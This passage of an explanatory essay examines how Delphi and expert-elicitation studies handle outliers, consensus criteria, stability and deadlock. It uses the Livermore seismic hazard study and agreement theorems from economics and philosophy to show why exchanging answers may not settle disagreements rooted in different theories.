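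The Livermore study is a good example of what can happen when organisers average in an unusual answer, although it wasn't a Delphi study. Budnitz and colleagues say that Livermore kept interaction between the experts to a minimum because it didn't want to influence their choice of models.

The unusual answer came from the fifth ground-motion expert. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Basis for Recommendations* (1992), part of a standard for using the results, describes them as "extremely sensitive" to this expert's input, especially at sites on rock. According to another part of the standard, the *Seismic Working Group Meeting of March 11, 1991* (1992), Expert 5 had used ground-motion data from the western United States to build a model for the East. The model relied on intensity, a measure of an earthquake's effects on people and buildings. Two outside analysts questioned the assumptions behind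 this approach and whether the model fitted instrument records from the East as well as the other experts' models did. The dispute was about what western earthquakes can tell us about eastern ones, and didn't arise simply because Expert 5 had misread the question.

One expert could have so much influence because the probabilities differed by orders of magnitude. The National Research Council's *Introduction* to its review of the Budnitz report points out that an arithmetic average gives the most weight to the largest numbers. Suppose four experts put the yearly probability of dangerous shaking at 1 in 100,000 and a fifth puts it at 1 in 1,000. The mean is about 1 in 4,800, which is 21 times the other four's estimate. If the fifth expert had instead said 1 in 10 million, the mean would have been only 20% below the other four's estimate. An unusually high estimate therefore affects the mean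 far more than an unusually low one. Livermore itself thought the mean was a poor way to compare sites.

The Department of Energy's working group left Expert 5 out of one draft and put the expert back in the next. A reviewer quoted in the department's *Part A Comments* (1992) objected that including the expert raised the estimated ground acceleration by about 25% to 40%. The group left Expert 5 out again in its final *Seismic Hazard Position* (1992), by which time the expert had changed the model.

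#### Other causes of the high estimates

Expert 5 was not the only reason the earlier hazard estimates were high. Livermore questioned its experts again in 1992 and 1993, and Sobel reports that the mean hazard fell by a factor of 5 to 30 for shaking at a fifth of the acceleration due to gravity. Updating the ground-motion models reduced it by a factor of 1 to 10, depending on the site. Updating the estimates of how often earthquakes occur, to which Expert 5 had not contributed, reduced it by a factor of about 5.

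Some of the estimated earthquake frequencies had been absurd. The department's *Risk Engineering, Inc. Summary Issues* (1992) mentions an expert whose range for Charleston, South Carolina, ran from one earthquake above magnitude 5 every 20 days to one every 2,290 years.

The way Livermore had asked the question helps to explain this. The experts had to describe earthquake frequency using the formula

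log₁₀ N = a − bm

where N is the number of earthquakes a year of at least magnitude m. They gave estimates of a and b, and a range of uncertainty for each. Suppose an expert's best estimates are a = 3 and b = 0.9, which imply a magnitude 5 earthquake about every 32 years. If a could be as high as 3.5 and b as low as 0.7, both of which may look like modest changes, the formula gives one every year. With a = 2.5 and b = 1.1, it gives one every 1,000 years. An expert could easily agree to both ranges without noticing what they implied together.

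In the second exercise, Livermore interviewed the experts, showed them historical records and asked directly how often earthquakes of particular magnitudes would occur. Their uncertainty fell sharply, but their preferred values hardly changed. Much of the apparent disagreement had therefore come from how the question was asked, and the organisers could remove it without changing anyone's theory.

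### How seismologists responded

A rival study by the electricity industry had produced much lower estimates. The government and the industry asked Budnitz and colleagues to recommend a better method, and the group concluded that differences in procedure mattered more than differences in science. They wanted experts to discuss their models face to face, with a facilitator who took responsibility for the final result and didn't have to weight everyone equally.

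Budnitz and colleagues define an "outlier expert" as someone whose interpretation is far from the rest of the panel's and who can't support it with solid data or reasoning. Their example is an expert who was certain that earthquakes of the highest possible intensity would occur throughout the northwestern United States. On a panel of five, this person has a fifth of the weight, and a facilitator who reduced that weight would seem to be overruling a qualified scientist. Budnitz and colleagues avoid this by asking the panel to represent the whole scientific community. If the expert admits that only one in 100 specialists holds this opinion, the facilitator can give it a weight of 1/100.

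The facilitator then has to judge only how common an opinion is, not whether it is correct. That is easier to defend to a regulator, but a lone expert may still be right. The definition also leaves the facilitator and the other panellists to decide whether the expert's reasoning is solid. People who reject the expert's framework may well think the expert has no good reasons, even when they really disagree about what counts as a good reason.

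Budnitz and colleagues also want panellists to evaluate all the credible models instead of promoting their own. They quote rules from a study of Yucca Mountain, a proposed nuclear waste site in Nevada, that let the organisers consider removing anyone who championed one model and excluded all others. This guards against experts who ignore the evidence. But if the organisers remove someone for refusing to give weight to rival theories, the remaining answers will be closer together for the same reason as when a dissenter drops out.

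Their approach revealed some agreement that a simple vote would have missed. In their workshops on ground motion, the experts disagreed about which model to use if they could choose only one. When they instead divided weights among all the models, their weights were very similar.

The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission says that seismologists have applied the process consistently since then. But unusual models can still dominate an average. OpenSHA's *NSHM23 Hazard Maps*, which presents results from the 2023 US national hazard model, warns of this. One of its maps shows where the mean falls within the full range of results at each location, so readers can see where a few extreme models have probably pulled the mean away from the median.

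## How a study decides that a panel has agreed, split or stalled

Publishing every answer lets readers see how divided a panel was, but the organisers usually still have to say whether it agreed. To do that, they need a consensus criterion, such as "at least 75% of the experts must rate this item as important". *Use of Delphi in health sciences research* cites a review that found about 26% of Delphi studies never defined one.

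*Consensus methods for medical and health services research* distinguishes how far each expert agrees with a statement from how far the experts agree with one another. If all 20 members of a panel strongly reject a proposal, the panel has a perfect consensus even though no member agrees with the proposal.

### Measuring agreement

The most common measure of consensus is the percentage of experts whose ratings fall in a chosen part of the scale. Schifano and Niederberger (2025), in *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus*, reviewed 287 studies and found that 81% used it. Thresholds ranged from 40% to 100%, and the most common were 70%, 75% and 80%. These thresholds are conventions. Drumm and colleagues mention a proposal to require unanimity on matters of life and death, and a bare majority on matters of preference.

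Suppose 100 experts rate a statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Twenty choose 3, 55 choose 4 and 25 choose 5. If the rule is that at least 75% must choose 4 or 5, the panel has agreed, because 80% did. But if the organisers also require more than 60% to choose the median answer, the panel has not agreed, because the median is 4 and only 55% chose it.

Both verdicts are defensible, since the panel leans towards the statement but its members differ about how strongly. Organisers who choose the rule after seeing the answers can pick the verdict they prefer. *An introduction to Delphi studies and consensus methods for genetic counselors* advises them to set the stopping conditions before collecting data. In Schifano and Niederberger's review, only 36% of studies reported defining consensus in advance, 3% defined it afterwards, and 61% didn't say.

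Other rules use the spread of the answers. A common one for a five-point scale is that the interquartile range must be no more than 1. Some organisers use the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean:

CV = standard deviation / mean

*Protocol for developing an evidence-based expert consensus on efficacy evaluation*, a plan for a study of tic disorders in children, requires at least 75% of the panel to choose 7 or 9 on a nine-point scale, with a coefficient of variation of no more than 25%.

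When experts use a rating scale, the same amount of disagreement produces a higher coefficient of variation if the ratings are low. If half of a panel chooses 7 and half chooses 9, the mean is 8, the standard deviation is 1 and the coefficient is 12.5%. If half chooses 1 and half chooses 3, the experts are just as far apart, but the mean is 2 and the coefficient is 50%. A panel would therefore meet a 25% limit much more easily by agreeing that something is important than by agreeing that it is unimportant.

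#### Rankings

When experts rank several items, organisers can use Kendall's W, which runs from 0 to 1. *Strategic equity compensation*, a Delphi study of how companies should award shares to employees, uses this formula:

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

Here m is the number of experts and n is the number of items. To find S, the organisers add up the ranks each item received, subtract the average total from each item's total, square the differences and add up the squares.

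If four experts rank three items in the same order, the items' rank totals are 4, 8 and 12. S is then 32, and W is 1. If two of the experts reverse the order, every total is 8, so S and W are both 0. A large panel that ranked the items at random would also score close to 0, so W can't distinguish two opposing camps from a panel with no shared pattern. W also depends only on the order of the items. Two experts who rank them in the same order will have a W of 1, even if one considers all three vital and the other considers all three nearly worthless.

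W is fairly sensitive to a minority, though. *Italian consensus on pediatric myopia* required a W of at least 0.70 for rankings. If most of a panel ranks the items identically and the rest rank them in reverse, W falls below 0.70 once the dissenters exceed about 8% of the panel.

### Spotting a split

Suppose 20 experts rate a proposal from 1 to 9, and ten choose 2 while the other ten choose 8. The mean and median are both 5, which nobody chose. Anyone who saw only the average would think the panel was neutral, when half of it dislikes the proposal and half likes it.

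The interquartile range is 6, which at least shows that the experts are far apart. But it would also be 6 if six experts had chosen 2, eight had chosen 5 and six had chosen 8, leaving a sizeable group in the middle.

A lopsided split is easier to miss. If 16 experts choose 9 and four choose 1, the lower and upper quartiles are both 9, so the interquartile range is zero.

| Answers | Share at the favourable end | Median | Mean | Interquartile range | Coefficient of variation |
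|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-point scale: 20 choose 3, 55 choose 4, 25 choose 5 | 80% choose 4 or 5 | 4 | 4.05 | 0.5 | 17% |
| Nine-point scale: 10 choose 2, 10 choose 8 | 50% choose 7 to 9 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 60% |
| Nine-point scale: 4 choose 1, 16 choose 9 | 80% choose 7 to 9 | 9 | 7.4 | 0 | 43% |

The panel in the bottom row would pass an 80% rule and any rule about the interquartile range, even though a fifth of its members oppose the proposal as strongly as the scale allows. Organisers can guard against this by also limiting the share of opponents. In *Developing the FIGO‐IPPS “R U MOVVING SOMe” classification system*, a Delphi study of chronic pelvic pain, a statement passed only if its mean rating was at least 7 out of 9 and fewer than 15% of the panel rated it 3 or lower. These 20 experts would meet the first requirement but fail the second.

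A histogram of the ratings can also help reveal a split. Scheibe, Skutsch and Schofer, in a chapter of the Linstone and Turoff collection, warned that ordinary consensus rules can miss an "important and apparently insoluble cleft of opinion". They thought such a cleft deserved special attention because Delphi tends to pull opinions towards the centre. If a split survives several rounds, the experts probably do disagree.

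### Whether the answers have settled

Scheibe and colleagues proposed that organisers should check whether the panel's answers have stopped changing, whether or not the experts agree. This is known as stability. For each possible rating, the organisers count how many experts chose it in one round and how many chose it in the next. They add up the differences, ignoring whether each is a rise or a fall, and divide by twice the number of experts:

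change = Σₖ |nₖ(t+1) − nₖ(t)| / 2N

Here nₖ(t) is the number of experts who chose rating k in round t, and N is the size of the panel. The 2 is there because an expert who changes their rating leaves one column of the histogram and joins another, so each change is counted twice.

They tried this with 21 members of a transport-planning class, who rated nine goals for an imaginary road scheme over four rounds. For one goal, the differences between the first and second rounds added up to 12, a change of 12/42, or 28.6%. Between the second and third rounds they added up to 4, a change of 9.5%.

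Some people will inevitably change their ratings between rounds. About 15% of those who had already chosen the most popular rating moved away from it, so Scheibe and colleagues treated any change below 15% as noise. They admitted that no statistical theory supported this cut-off. By this standard, the answers for eight of the nine goals had settled by the third round, although three only just met it. The change for the remaining goal had grown from 24% to 33%.

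If half the panel chooses 2, half chooses 8, and everyone repeats their answer in the next round, the panel is stable but split. In 1979 Dajani, Sincoff and Talley proposed that organisers should check for stability first, and only then classify the result as a consensus, a majority, a division into two camps or something looser. *A consensus privacy metrics framework for synthetic data* did much the same. Its rounds stopped when the answers were stable, to avoid forcing a consensus, and it then classified an interquartile range of up to 1 as a consensus and anything wider as a "stable plurality".

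The histogram can hide individual changes. If everyone who chose 2 switched to 8, and everyone who chose 8 switched to 2, the histogram would look the same. Scheibe and colleagues accepted this because they were interested in the opinion of the group. *Development of outcomes for evaluating emergency care triage* followed individuals instead, and counted an item as stable if 70% of the answers stayed on the same side of the scale.

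#### Misleading tests of stability

Kalaian and Kasim (2012), in *Terminating Sequential Delphi Survey Data Collection*, suggest using standard statistical tests to decide when to stop. Their own example shows that such tests can miss substantial changes in a panel's answers. It uses invented ratings from 11 experts on a five-point scale. Between two rounds, the mean rises from 2.73 to 3.55, the standard deviation rises from 1.10 to 1.57, and ten of the 11 experts change their answers. A paired t-test, which checks whether the average change differs from zero, gives a p-value of 0.18. They conclude that there was little change and that the organisers should drop the item from the next round.

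The formula from Scheibe and colleagues gives a change of 55%. With so few experts, a test can easily miss a large change, so a non-significant result is not evidence that the answers are stable. Kalaian and Kasim themselves recommend the t-test only for panels of at least 30. The synthetic data study used a different test but also treated a p-value above 0.05 as stability.

Kalaian and Kasim also suggest comparing the coefficient of variation in successive rounds, and treat a difference near zero as a sign of both stability and consensus. But if ten experts choose 2 and ten choose 8 in both rounds, the coefficient is 60% each time and the difference is zero. Organisers using this test would declare a consensus even though the panel is still evenly split.

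#### Stopping too soon

Only 9% of the studies in Schifano and Niederberger's review stopped because the answers were stable. 30% stopped after a fixed number of rounds, 23% stopped when the panel reached consensus, and 46% didn't report why they stopped. Over half ran three rounds and more than a third ran two. In the six-round experiment in *The Delphi Technique* (1986), the groups' answers became stable only after the fourth round.

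Scheibe and colleagues showed that stopping early can give a misleading result. After the first round, they gave the class a false histogram for one goal, with a mean very different from the real one. In the second round, several people moved towards the false mean. By the third, most of the answers had moved back, although they remained slightly lower than at the start. If the study had ended after two rounds, its result would have reflected the false feedback.

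An early split may also disappear. Holey, Feeley and colleagues (2007) asked 12 people about eight statements in *An exploration of the use of simple statistics to measure consensus*. In the first round, 50% agreed or strongly agreed with one of the statements and 42% disagreed. In the second, 80% strongly agreed and 20% disagreed, and in the third everyone agreed or strongly agreed. A rule of stopping at 75% agreement would have ended the questioning after the second round, when 20% still disagreed.

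Many organisers stop asking about an item once it meets the consensus criterion. This keeps the questionnaire short, but Schifano and Niederberger point out that nobody can then check whether the agreement would have lasted.

The consensus threshold may affect participants' answers. Schifano and Niederberger describe an experiment by Barrios and colleagues in which people were more likely to move towards the group's view when they learned that over 75% of the group agreed. Scheibe and colleagues found that the people who conformed most to the majority were less satisfied with the process. The researchers feared that some participants would "capitulate, but only on paper" and later return to their old opinions.

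### What to do about a deadlock

A panel is deadlocked when its answers are stable but split or widely spread. The organisers can reword the item, divide it into several items, ask for more reasons, hold another round or stop. To choose sensibly, they need to know why the experts disagree.

If the organisers don't have reasons from both camps, they should ask for them. The classic rule, which requires reasons only from experts whose answers fall outside the middle half, doesn't help when ten experts choose 2 and ten choose 8. The quartiles are then 2 and 8, so nobody has to explain their answer. Sending the panel the median would also do harm, because it could draw both camps towards 5 before either had heard the other's arguments.

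The experts' reasons may show that they understood the item differently, in which case the organisers should reword it. In the pelvic pain study, the organisers planned to revise unresolved statements based on the panel's comments and present them again, up to a third round. But a reworded item is a new question, so a change in the answers doesn't show that anyone has changed their mind. The organisers need two rounds with the new wording before they can judge whether the answers are stable.

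Some items contain two questions, like the fusion question that Eisbernd criticised. Asking when fusion power would be possible, and separately when it would be cheap enough, would have shown whether the experts disagreed about the physics, the economics or both.

Another round makes sense if one camp has evidence or an argument that the other hasn't considered, but much less sense if the organisers would only be repeating the same reasons. Schifano and Niederberger warn that some panellists may go along with the majority just to end the study, and each extra round gives them more reason to. Under the tic disorder protocol, items go to a meeting if enough experts agree but their ratings are too spread out. A meeting allows proper discussion but brings back the social pressures that RAND designed Delphi to avoid.

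If both camps understand the item the same way, have seen each other's reasons and still give the same answers, the organisers should stop and report the two positions separately instead of averaging them. The report should include how many experts hold each position, their reasons, and what evidence would change their minds. Helmer wrote in 1967 that even a panel that had divided into two schools of thought could "help to clarify the issue even in the absence of a group consensus", because the process would bring out the reasoning behind each position. Some later designs, such as the Policy Delphi, are meant to bring out disagreement from the start.

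### When Delphi experts disagreed about Delphi

Niederberger, Schifano and colleagues (2024), in *Delphi studies in social and health sciences*, used a Delphi study to decide what researchers should report about their Delphi studies. They drew up 65 draft items and invited people who had published on the method or used it repeatedly. Ninety-one people answered the first round, 69 the second and 56 the third. The respondents rated how important it was to report each item on a scale from 1 to 7.

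The organisers fixed the rules in advance. An item went into the guideline if at least 75% of its ratings were 6 or 7. From the second round on, they discarded an item if fewer than half of its ratings were 6 or 7. The panel accepted 38 items, the organisers discarded 12, and 15 remained in dispute after the third round. The accepted items included the definition of consensus, with 95% support, and the way a study handles dissent, with 86%.

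None of the three items about theory made it into the guideline:

| Should a study report ... | Ratings of 6 or 7 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| its position in the philosophy of science, such as realist or constructivist? | 20% | Discarded after round two |
| its presuppositions? | 46% | Discarded after round two |
| whether it is qualitative, quantitative or mixed research? | 52% | Still in dispute after round three |

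The comments on the last of these show two incompatible ideas of what Delphi is. Some panellists considered it a quantitative method whose results have general validity, and one wrote that a qualitative questionnaire was "not Delphi". Others considered it qualitative because its purpose was communication and discussion. Niederberger and colleagues say that quantitative studies should meet standards such as reliability, while more qualitative ones should meet standards such as transparency, so two experts could disagree about whether the same Delphi study was good.

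The panel made progress on practical matters, which made the guideline more useful. But the distinction between discarded and disputed items is less clear than it looks. Niederberger and colleagues describe an "agreement to exclude" items about theory. That fairly describes the item with 20% support, but the item with 46% split the panel almost evenly, and the item with 52% stayed in the study only because it fell on the other side of a cut-off. The percentages also don't show whether the other panellists were hostile or lukewarm, since a rating of 5 counts the same as a rating of 1.

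Some results depended on a single person's rating. For the item on reporting a study's external validity, meaning how far its findings apply elsewhere, 39 of about 53 ratings were high, or 74%. One more high rating would have put it in the guideline. An item on illustrating the Delphi process, for example with a flow chart, was included with exactly 75%, so one fewer high rating would have kept it out. Niederberger and colleagues suggest that a future version could list the items that narrowly missed as desirable.

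The organisers also removed items as soon as the panel accepted them, so we don't know whether support for them was stable. By the third round the panel had lost 35 of its original 91 members, and those who remained were mostly from the health sciences. A panel with more social scientists might have cared more about theory.

The study also didn't really test whether Delphi rounds can reconcile experts with different theories. The respondents saw a summary of one another's arguments before the second round, but before the third the organisers sent only statistics and reworded items. More importantly, the panel was asked only whether authors should have to say if their research was qualitative or quantitative, not which of the two Delphi is. Someone certain that all Delphi studies are quantitative might have given that requirement a low rating because the answer seemed obvious, and so might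 someone certain that they are all qualitative.

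## Why exchanging answers may not settle a disagreement about theory

People who start from the same assumptions and reason perfectly can't keep disagreeing once they have fully exchanged their conclusions. Mathematicians and economists have proved several versions of this result, and these proofs are the best case for expecting a Delphi panel to converge for good reasons. But they require the panellists to have a lot in common before they exchange anything.

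### Agreement theorems

*Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) proves that if two people have the same priors, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, those posteriors must be equal, even if the two people have quite different information. Their priors are the probabilities they assign before receiving any private information, and their posteriors are the ones they assign afterwards. Common knowledge means that both people know the posteriors, each knows that the other knows them, each knows that the other knows this, and so on.

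Aumann's illustration uses a coin of unknown bias, with every degree of bias equally likely. Two people each toss it once in private. One gets heads and puts the probability of heads on the next toss at 2/3, while the other gets tails and puts it at 1/3. When they tell each other these figures, each can work out what the other saw. Both then know that the coin has landed once on each side, so both change their estimate to 1/2.

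To prove this, let K be everything that is common knowledge between the two people. Anything the first person could have seen privately, consistent with K, must lead to the same posterior, q₁, because otherwise q₁ would not be common knowledge. Averaging over these possibilities shows that the probability of the event given K alone is also q₁. The same argument for the second person gives q₂. People with the same prior must calculate the same probability from K, so q₁ = q₂. If their priors differ, they may calculate different probabilities from K, and the proof fails.

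Panellists don't begin a Delphi study with common knowledge of one another's answers. *We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) showed that two people with the same prior can reach it by taking turns announcing and revising their probabilities, provided that the number of things each might have learned is finite. But for any number of steps, there is a case in which both people keep repeating their conflicting probabilities until the last step, and then agree.

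One of Aumann's examples, slightly adapted, shows how this can happen. A ball is equally likely to be under any of four cups, numbered 1 to 4, and Anna and Ben estimate the probability that it is under cup 1 or cup 4. Anna knows only whether the ball is under one of the first two cups or one of the last two. Ben knows only whether it is under cup 4. The ball is under cup 1.

- In the first round, Anna says 50%. Ben, who has ruled out cup 4, says 33%.
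- In the second round, neither moves. Ben's answer tells Anna that the ball isn't under cup 4, which she already knew. Anna would have said 50% whichever pair the ball was in, so her answer tells Ben nothing.
- In the third round, Ben moves to 50%. If the ball had been under cup 3, Anna would have worked this out from his first answer and dropped to zero. She didn't, so it must be under cup 1 or cup 2.

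An organiser who stopped because the answers were the same in the first two rounds would have reported a deadlock one round too early.

#### What the numbers can leave out

People can also agree without using everything they know. In an example from LessWrong's review of the 1982 paper, Alice and Bob each privately roll a die and estimate the probability that they rolled the same number. Both say 1/6 whatever they rolled, so they agree immediately and learn nothing. If they had shared their rolls, they would have known the answer. Such cases are rare in a mathematical sense, because with slightly uneven dice each roll would give a different probability. But in the review's uneven-dice example, some of these probabilities differ by only a tenth of a percentage point, and few experts make forecasts that precise.

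The review also gives an example in which two people who already agree should both become more confident. A coin lands on heads either 90% or 10% of the time, and both are equally likely. Two people each see one of two tosses, chosen at random, and both see heads. Each is therefore 90% sure that the coin favours heads. When one of them announces this, the other learns that the first also saw heads, though possibly on the same toss, and becomes about 94% sure. Averaging their two estimates would leave both at 90%. Ideal reasoners use a colleague's answer as evidence of what the colleague has seen, and the averaging models of opinion change leave this out.

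Delphi panellists usually see a summary of the panel's answers, which can be enough to produce agreement. In *Common Knowledge and Consensus with Aggregate Statistics*, McKelvey and Page (1983) showed that group members who share a prior will all reach the same probability if they revise their probabilities each time a suitable statistic of them is published. They mention Delphi as an application.

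Their proof covers the mean but not the median, which Delphi organisers commonly send. Suppose that one of three panellists knows for certain whether an event will happen, and the other two know nothing and say 50%. The median is 50% either way, so the others learn nothing from it, however many rounds they complete. The mean is 67% if the event will happen and 33% if it won't, so the other two could work out the answer from it.

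Real people only partly match this ideal. McKelvey and Page (1990), in *Public and Private Information*, tested the theory in an experiment and found that it roughly predicted what people did, but they pooled only some of their information. In the *Diverging Opinions* (2012) experiment, people continued to disagree even when they had enough information to reach agreement. They discounted information they had to infer from other people's actions, but not information they saw directly, which suggests that they trusted other people's judgement too little. This is another reason for organisers to share the evidence behind an answer as well as the answer.

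The pattern of answers is also weak evidence of how well people reasoned. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved in *Rational Dialogues* (2023) that almost any finite series of probabilities that two people announce in turn could begin a perfectly rational exchange. The exception is when someone claims complete certainty and the other person doesn't immediately agree. In one of their examples, two people both say 25% for four announcements in a row and then both switch to 75%.

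People can also agree on an answer that isn't the best available. *Rational dialogs* (Polemarchakis, 2016) describes a case in which two people settle on 100% if one speaks first and on 50% if the other does, although each person starts with the same information either way.

### What the theorems require of a panel

Delphi studies meet some of the theorems' conditions better than others. Every panellist receives the same summary and can assume the others have too, so its contents are close to common knowledge. But panellists also need to know what kind of information the answers might be based on. In a second version of Aumann's coin example, each person tosses the coin four times. One gets three heads and the other gets one, so they again report 2/3 and 1/3. If neither knows how many tosses the other made, each may be inclined to trust their own tosses more. Further exchanges would still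 bring them together in theory, but a Delphi study would give them only two or three rounds, and anonymity would hide whether a figure came from a leading specialist or someone who had barely studied the question.

The panellists must also believe that their colleagues reason correctly. Aumann notes that people who respect one another may still suspect one another of systematic biases, and so could reasonably disagree.

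The shared prior is the most important condition here. The economist John Harsanyi had argued that people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for assigning different probabilities. Aumann thought that much of the work on reconciling probabilities, including Delphi, implicitly relied on this idea. In his view, reconciling probabilities makes sense if people are in effect exchanging information, but not if they have "innate" differences in their priors.

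Experts who hold rival theories could still have started from a shared prior. A theory can be true or false, so the experts could once have agreed on how probable each theory was and since learned different things. Their disagreement would then come from different information, and the theorems would apply. But no questionnaire could check this assumption, because it concerns what the experts would have thought before they learned anything about their field. Even if it were true, they would have to exchange everything that had led them to their theories, which might be decades of training and experience.

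### When the same result means different things

Two people with very different priors will eventually agree if they see enough of the same informative evidence, according to a well-known argument by the statistician Leonard Savage. The argument requires them to know how likely each piece of evidence would be if a given hypothesis were true. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, examined what happens when they are unsure of these probabilities.

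In their model, the world is in one of two states, A or B, and two people watch the same endless series of signals, each of which is either *a* or *b*. They eventually learn what share of the signals are *a*. Call this share r. If they are unsure how common *a* should be in each state, they still have to judge how plausible r is in state A, written f_A(r), and in state B, written f_B(r):

final odds of A = initial odds of A × f_A(r) / f_B(r)

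More signals won't bring the two people closer together, because both already know r. If they both put the ratio at 3, someone who began with a 10% probability of A ends at 25%, and someone who began at 50% ends at 75%. They end up 50 percentage points apart after seeing the same infinite amount of evidence. They may also disagree about the ratio.

Acemoglu and colleagues proved that even a tiny amount of uncertainty about the signals can leave a large and lasting disagreement. Whether it does depends on how people treat surprising evidence. In one central case, disagreement can persist if the probability of surprising frequencies falls off slowly, as in a Pareto distribution, but not if it falls off as fast as in a normal distribution. The two people's beliefs may also stay close for a long time before they diverge.

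People can be unsure whether a signal favours A or B. Acemoglu and colleagues give the example of a university president who hears that a certain journal publishes only exceptional work. She would think better of a candidate for promotion with five papers there than one with three. But if a candidate had 2,000, she would begin to doubt what she had heard about the journal.

In *Learning and Disagreement in an Uncertain World* (2006), an earlier version of this work, Acemoglu and colleagues showed that the same evidence can even push people further apart. They suggest that an economist who thinks subsidies don't affect investment is more likely to distrust a study that finds an effect. In the dementia example, the believer in ageing would also be more likely to distrust a survey that found few cases.

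They assume that people don't change their views when they learn that someone else disagrees, so their model leaves out what a Delphi study adds. Their results show only that giving a panel more shared evidence may not be enough to settle a disagreement. A smaller example can show whether exchanging answers would help.

#### Anna and Ben

Anna and Ben are forecasting whether a new technology will be in use within ten years, and both start at 10%. Then a laboratory trial succeeds. According to Anna's theory, progress in the laboratory usually leads to progress outside it, so a successful trial is five times as likely if the technology will be in use within ten years as if it won't. According to Ben's theory, the real obstacle is manufacturing, so a successful trial is equally likely either way. They should both revise their forecasts using Bayes' rule:

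new odds = old odds × (probability of the result if the technology will be in use / probability of the result if it won't)

A probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. After one successful trial, Anna multiplies these odds by 5 and gets 5 to 9, or 36%. After a second, she gets 25 to 9, or 74%. Ben multiplies by 1 each time, so he stays at 10%. A third expert, Clara, shares Anna's theory but starts at 50%.

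| Successful trials | Anna | Ben | Clara |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 50% |
| 1 | 36% | 10% | 83% |
| 2 | 74% | 10% | 96% |
| 3 | 93% | 10% | 99% |

Before the trials, Anna and Ben seem to agree, and Clara looks like the outlier. After three trials, Anna and Clara nearly agree, and Ben is far from both. An organiser who looked only at the first answers would have misjudged who disagreed with whom.

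Suppose Ben now learns that Anna's answer is 74%. If he knows her theory and has heard about both trials, he could have calculated that number himself, so he learns nothing new about the technology. If he doesn't know her theory, he might wonder whether she has heard of a trial he missed, but he could find out from her written reasons. Anna's answer gives him a reason to change his own only if it makes him doubt his theory.

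He may well have some doubts. Suppose the first trial's success was equally likely under both theories, and after the trial he gives Anna's theory a 20% chance of being right. His forecast should then be 0.2 × 36% + 0.8 × 10%, or about 15%. He might raise the 20% after hearing Anna's argument for her theory or seeing her record of past forecasts.

If Anna and Ben had instead averaged their answers after the first trial, both would have answered 23%. But when the second trial succeeded, Anna would have gone up to 60% and Ben would have stayed at 23%, because they had agreed on a number but not on how to respond to evidence. Organisers could check for this by asking panellists who seem to agree how they would revise their answers after a particular result.

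### Theories that each leave something out

Anna and Ben can't both be right about the trials. But experts may also disagree because each theory is correct but leaves out something that another includes. Mailath and Samuelson (2019), in *The Wisdom of a Confused Crowd*, studied people who reason from different models of this kind. One example is stock market forecasters, some of whom look at a company's sales and debts while others look at patterns in its past share price. Mailath and Samuelson assume that each person has unlimited data and interprets it correctly, except that they ignore whatever their model treats as irrelevant.

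One of their numerical examples can be restated with crops. Suppose that a crop fails when, and only when, a drought and a plague of insects occur in the same year, and that each occurs in half of all years, independently of the other. One agronomist's model includes only rainfall, and another's includes only insects. From the records, the first learns that the crop fails in half of all drought years, and the second learns that it fails in half of all insect years.

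In a year with a drought but no insects, the first agronomist puts the chance of crop failure at 50% and the second puts it at 0%. They can tell each other everything they know and neither will change their estimate, because each thinks the other's information is irrelevant. In a year with both drought and insects, they agree on 50%, even though the crop is certain to fail.

In that second case, no average of the two agronomists' answers could have been right. Mailath and Samuelson found more generally that the correct probability often lies outside the range of a group's answers. The agronomists in this simple example could quickly see what they had missed by checking the records, but experts forecasting something unprecedented have no such records.

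Mailath and Samuelson show that exchanging beliefs still brings a group's answers close together if the members' models have enough in common. The models don't need to be identical, but members must interpret their information in sufficiently similar ways. If the group as a whole also has enough information, its average answer will be close to the correct one, even when that information is widely scattered.

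### Whether to defer to an equally capable colleague

Philosophers have debated what someone like Ben should do when he discovers that an epistemic peer disagrees with him. An epistemic peer is someone who has the same evidence and is equally likely to judge it correctly. Lalumera describes conciliatory views, on which Ben should move towards the peer's opinion; steadfast views, on which he may keep his own; and views on which he should suspend judgement.

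The conciliatory view is most appealing in simple cases. If two friends add up a restaurant bill and one gets 46 euros and the other 48, neither has reason to favour their own arithmetic. On one version of the view, if one peer thinks a claim is 80% likely and another thinks it is 20% likely, both should move to 50%. The philosopher Thomas Kelly objects that if one of them has misjudged the evidence, the other will have given up a correct answer. Jennifer Lackey suggests that people should move less when they have good grounds for confidence. A doctor who has never seen lupus without a rash should defer more readily about a patient without one than a doctor who has seen many such cases.

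Richard Feldman argues that if one of two peers must have made a mistake, and neither has any reason to think it was the other, both should suspend judgement. That works for the restaurant bill, because the friends can then use a calculator, but in politics, morality and much of science it would leave people with hardly any opinions. It would also complicate a Delphi study, because a panellist who suspends judgement can't honestly give a probability. The organisers would need to offer "don't know" as an answer and report how many people chose it.

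Defenders of the steadfast view often deny that both people are in the same position. Alvin Goldman argues that the two people may use different standards for judging evidence, such as how much to trust animal tests or computer simulations. Catherine Elgin points out that someone can understand a colleague's reasons, and even respect them, without being convinced.

Much of this dispute depends on what philosophers call the Uniqueness Principle, the claim that a body of evidence supports only one verdict. If the principle is true, Anna and Ben can't both have responded correctly to the trials, and each has some reason to worry about being the one who got it wrong. If it is false, both may be reasonable, and Ben can keep his answer while accepting that Anna has made no mistake.

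Ben can't tell from either answer how far to move toward Anna's forecast. Even if only one verdict is correct, he should move halfway only if he thinks she is as likely as he is to be right about this question. If he thinks her theory leads her to misread laboratory trials, he won't regard her as a peer here, however much he admires her other work. And if several verdicts are reasonable, they still aren't all accurate, because the technology either will or won't be in use in ten years. Ben should therefore care whether people who think like Anna have made better forecasts than people who think like him.

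### Believing an answer or only accepting it

Lalumera uses the dementia study to argue that, of these views, some form of conciliation best describes what Delphi panellists do. If they had all been steadfast, she argues, they could never have come closer together. Suspending judgement doesn't fit either, because the panel had to produce a figure, and because scientists generally accept that the same evidence can support different theories.

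She also suggests that the panellists may have accepted the final figures without believing them. This relies on the idea that people can choose to use a claim as a premise even though they can't simply choose to believe it.

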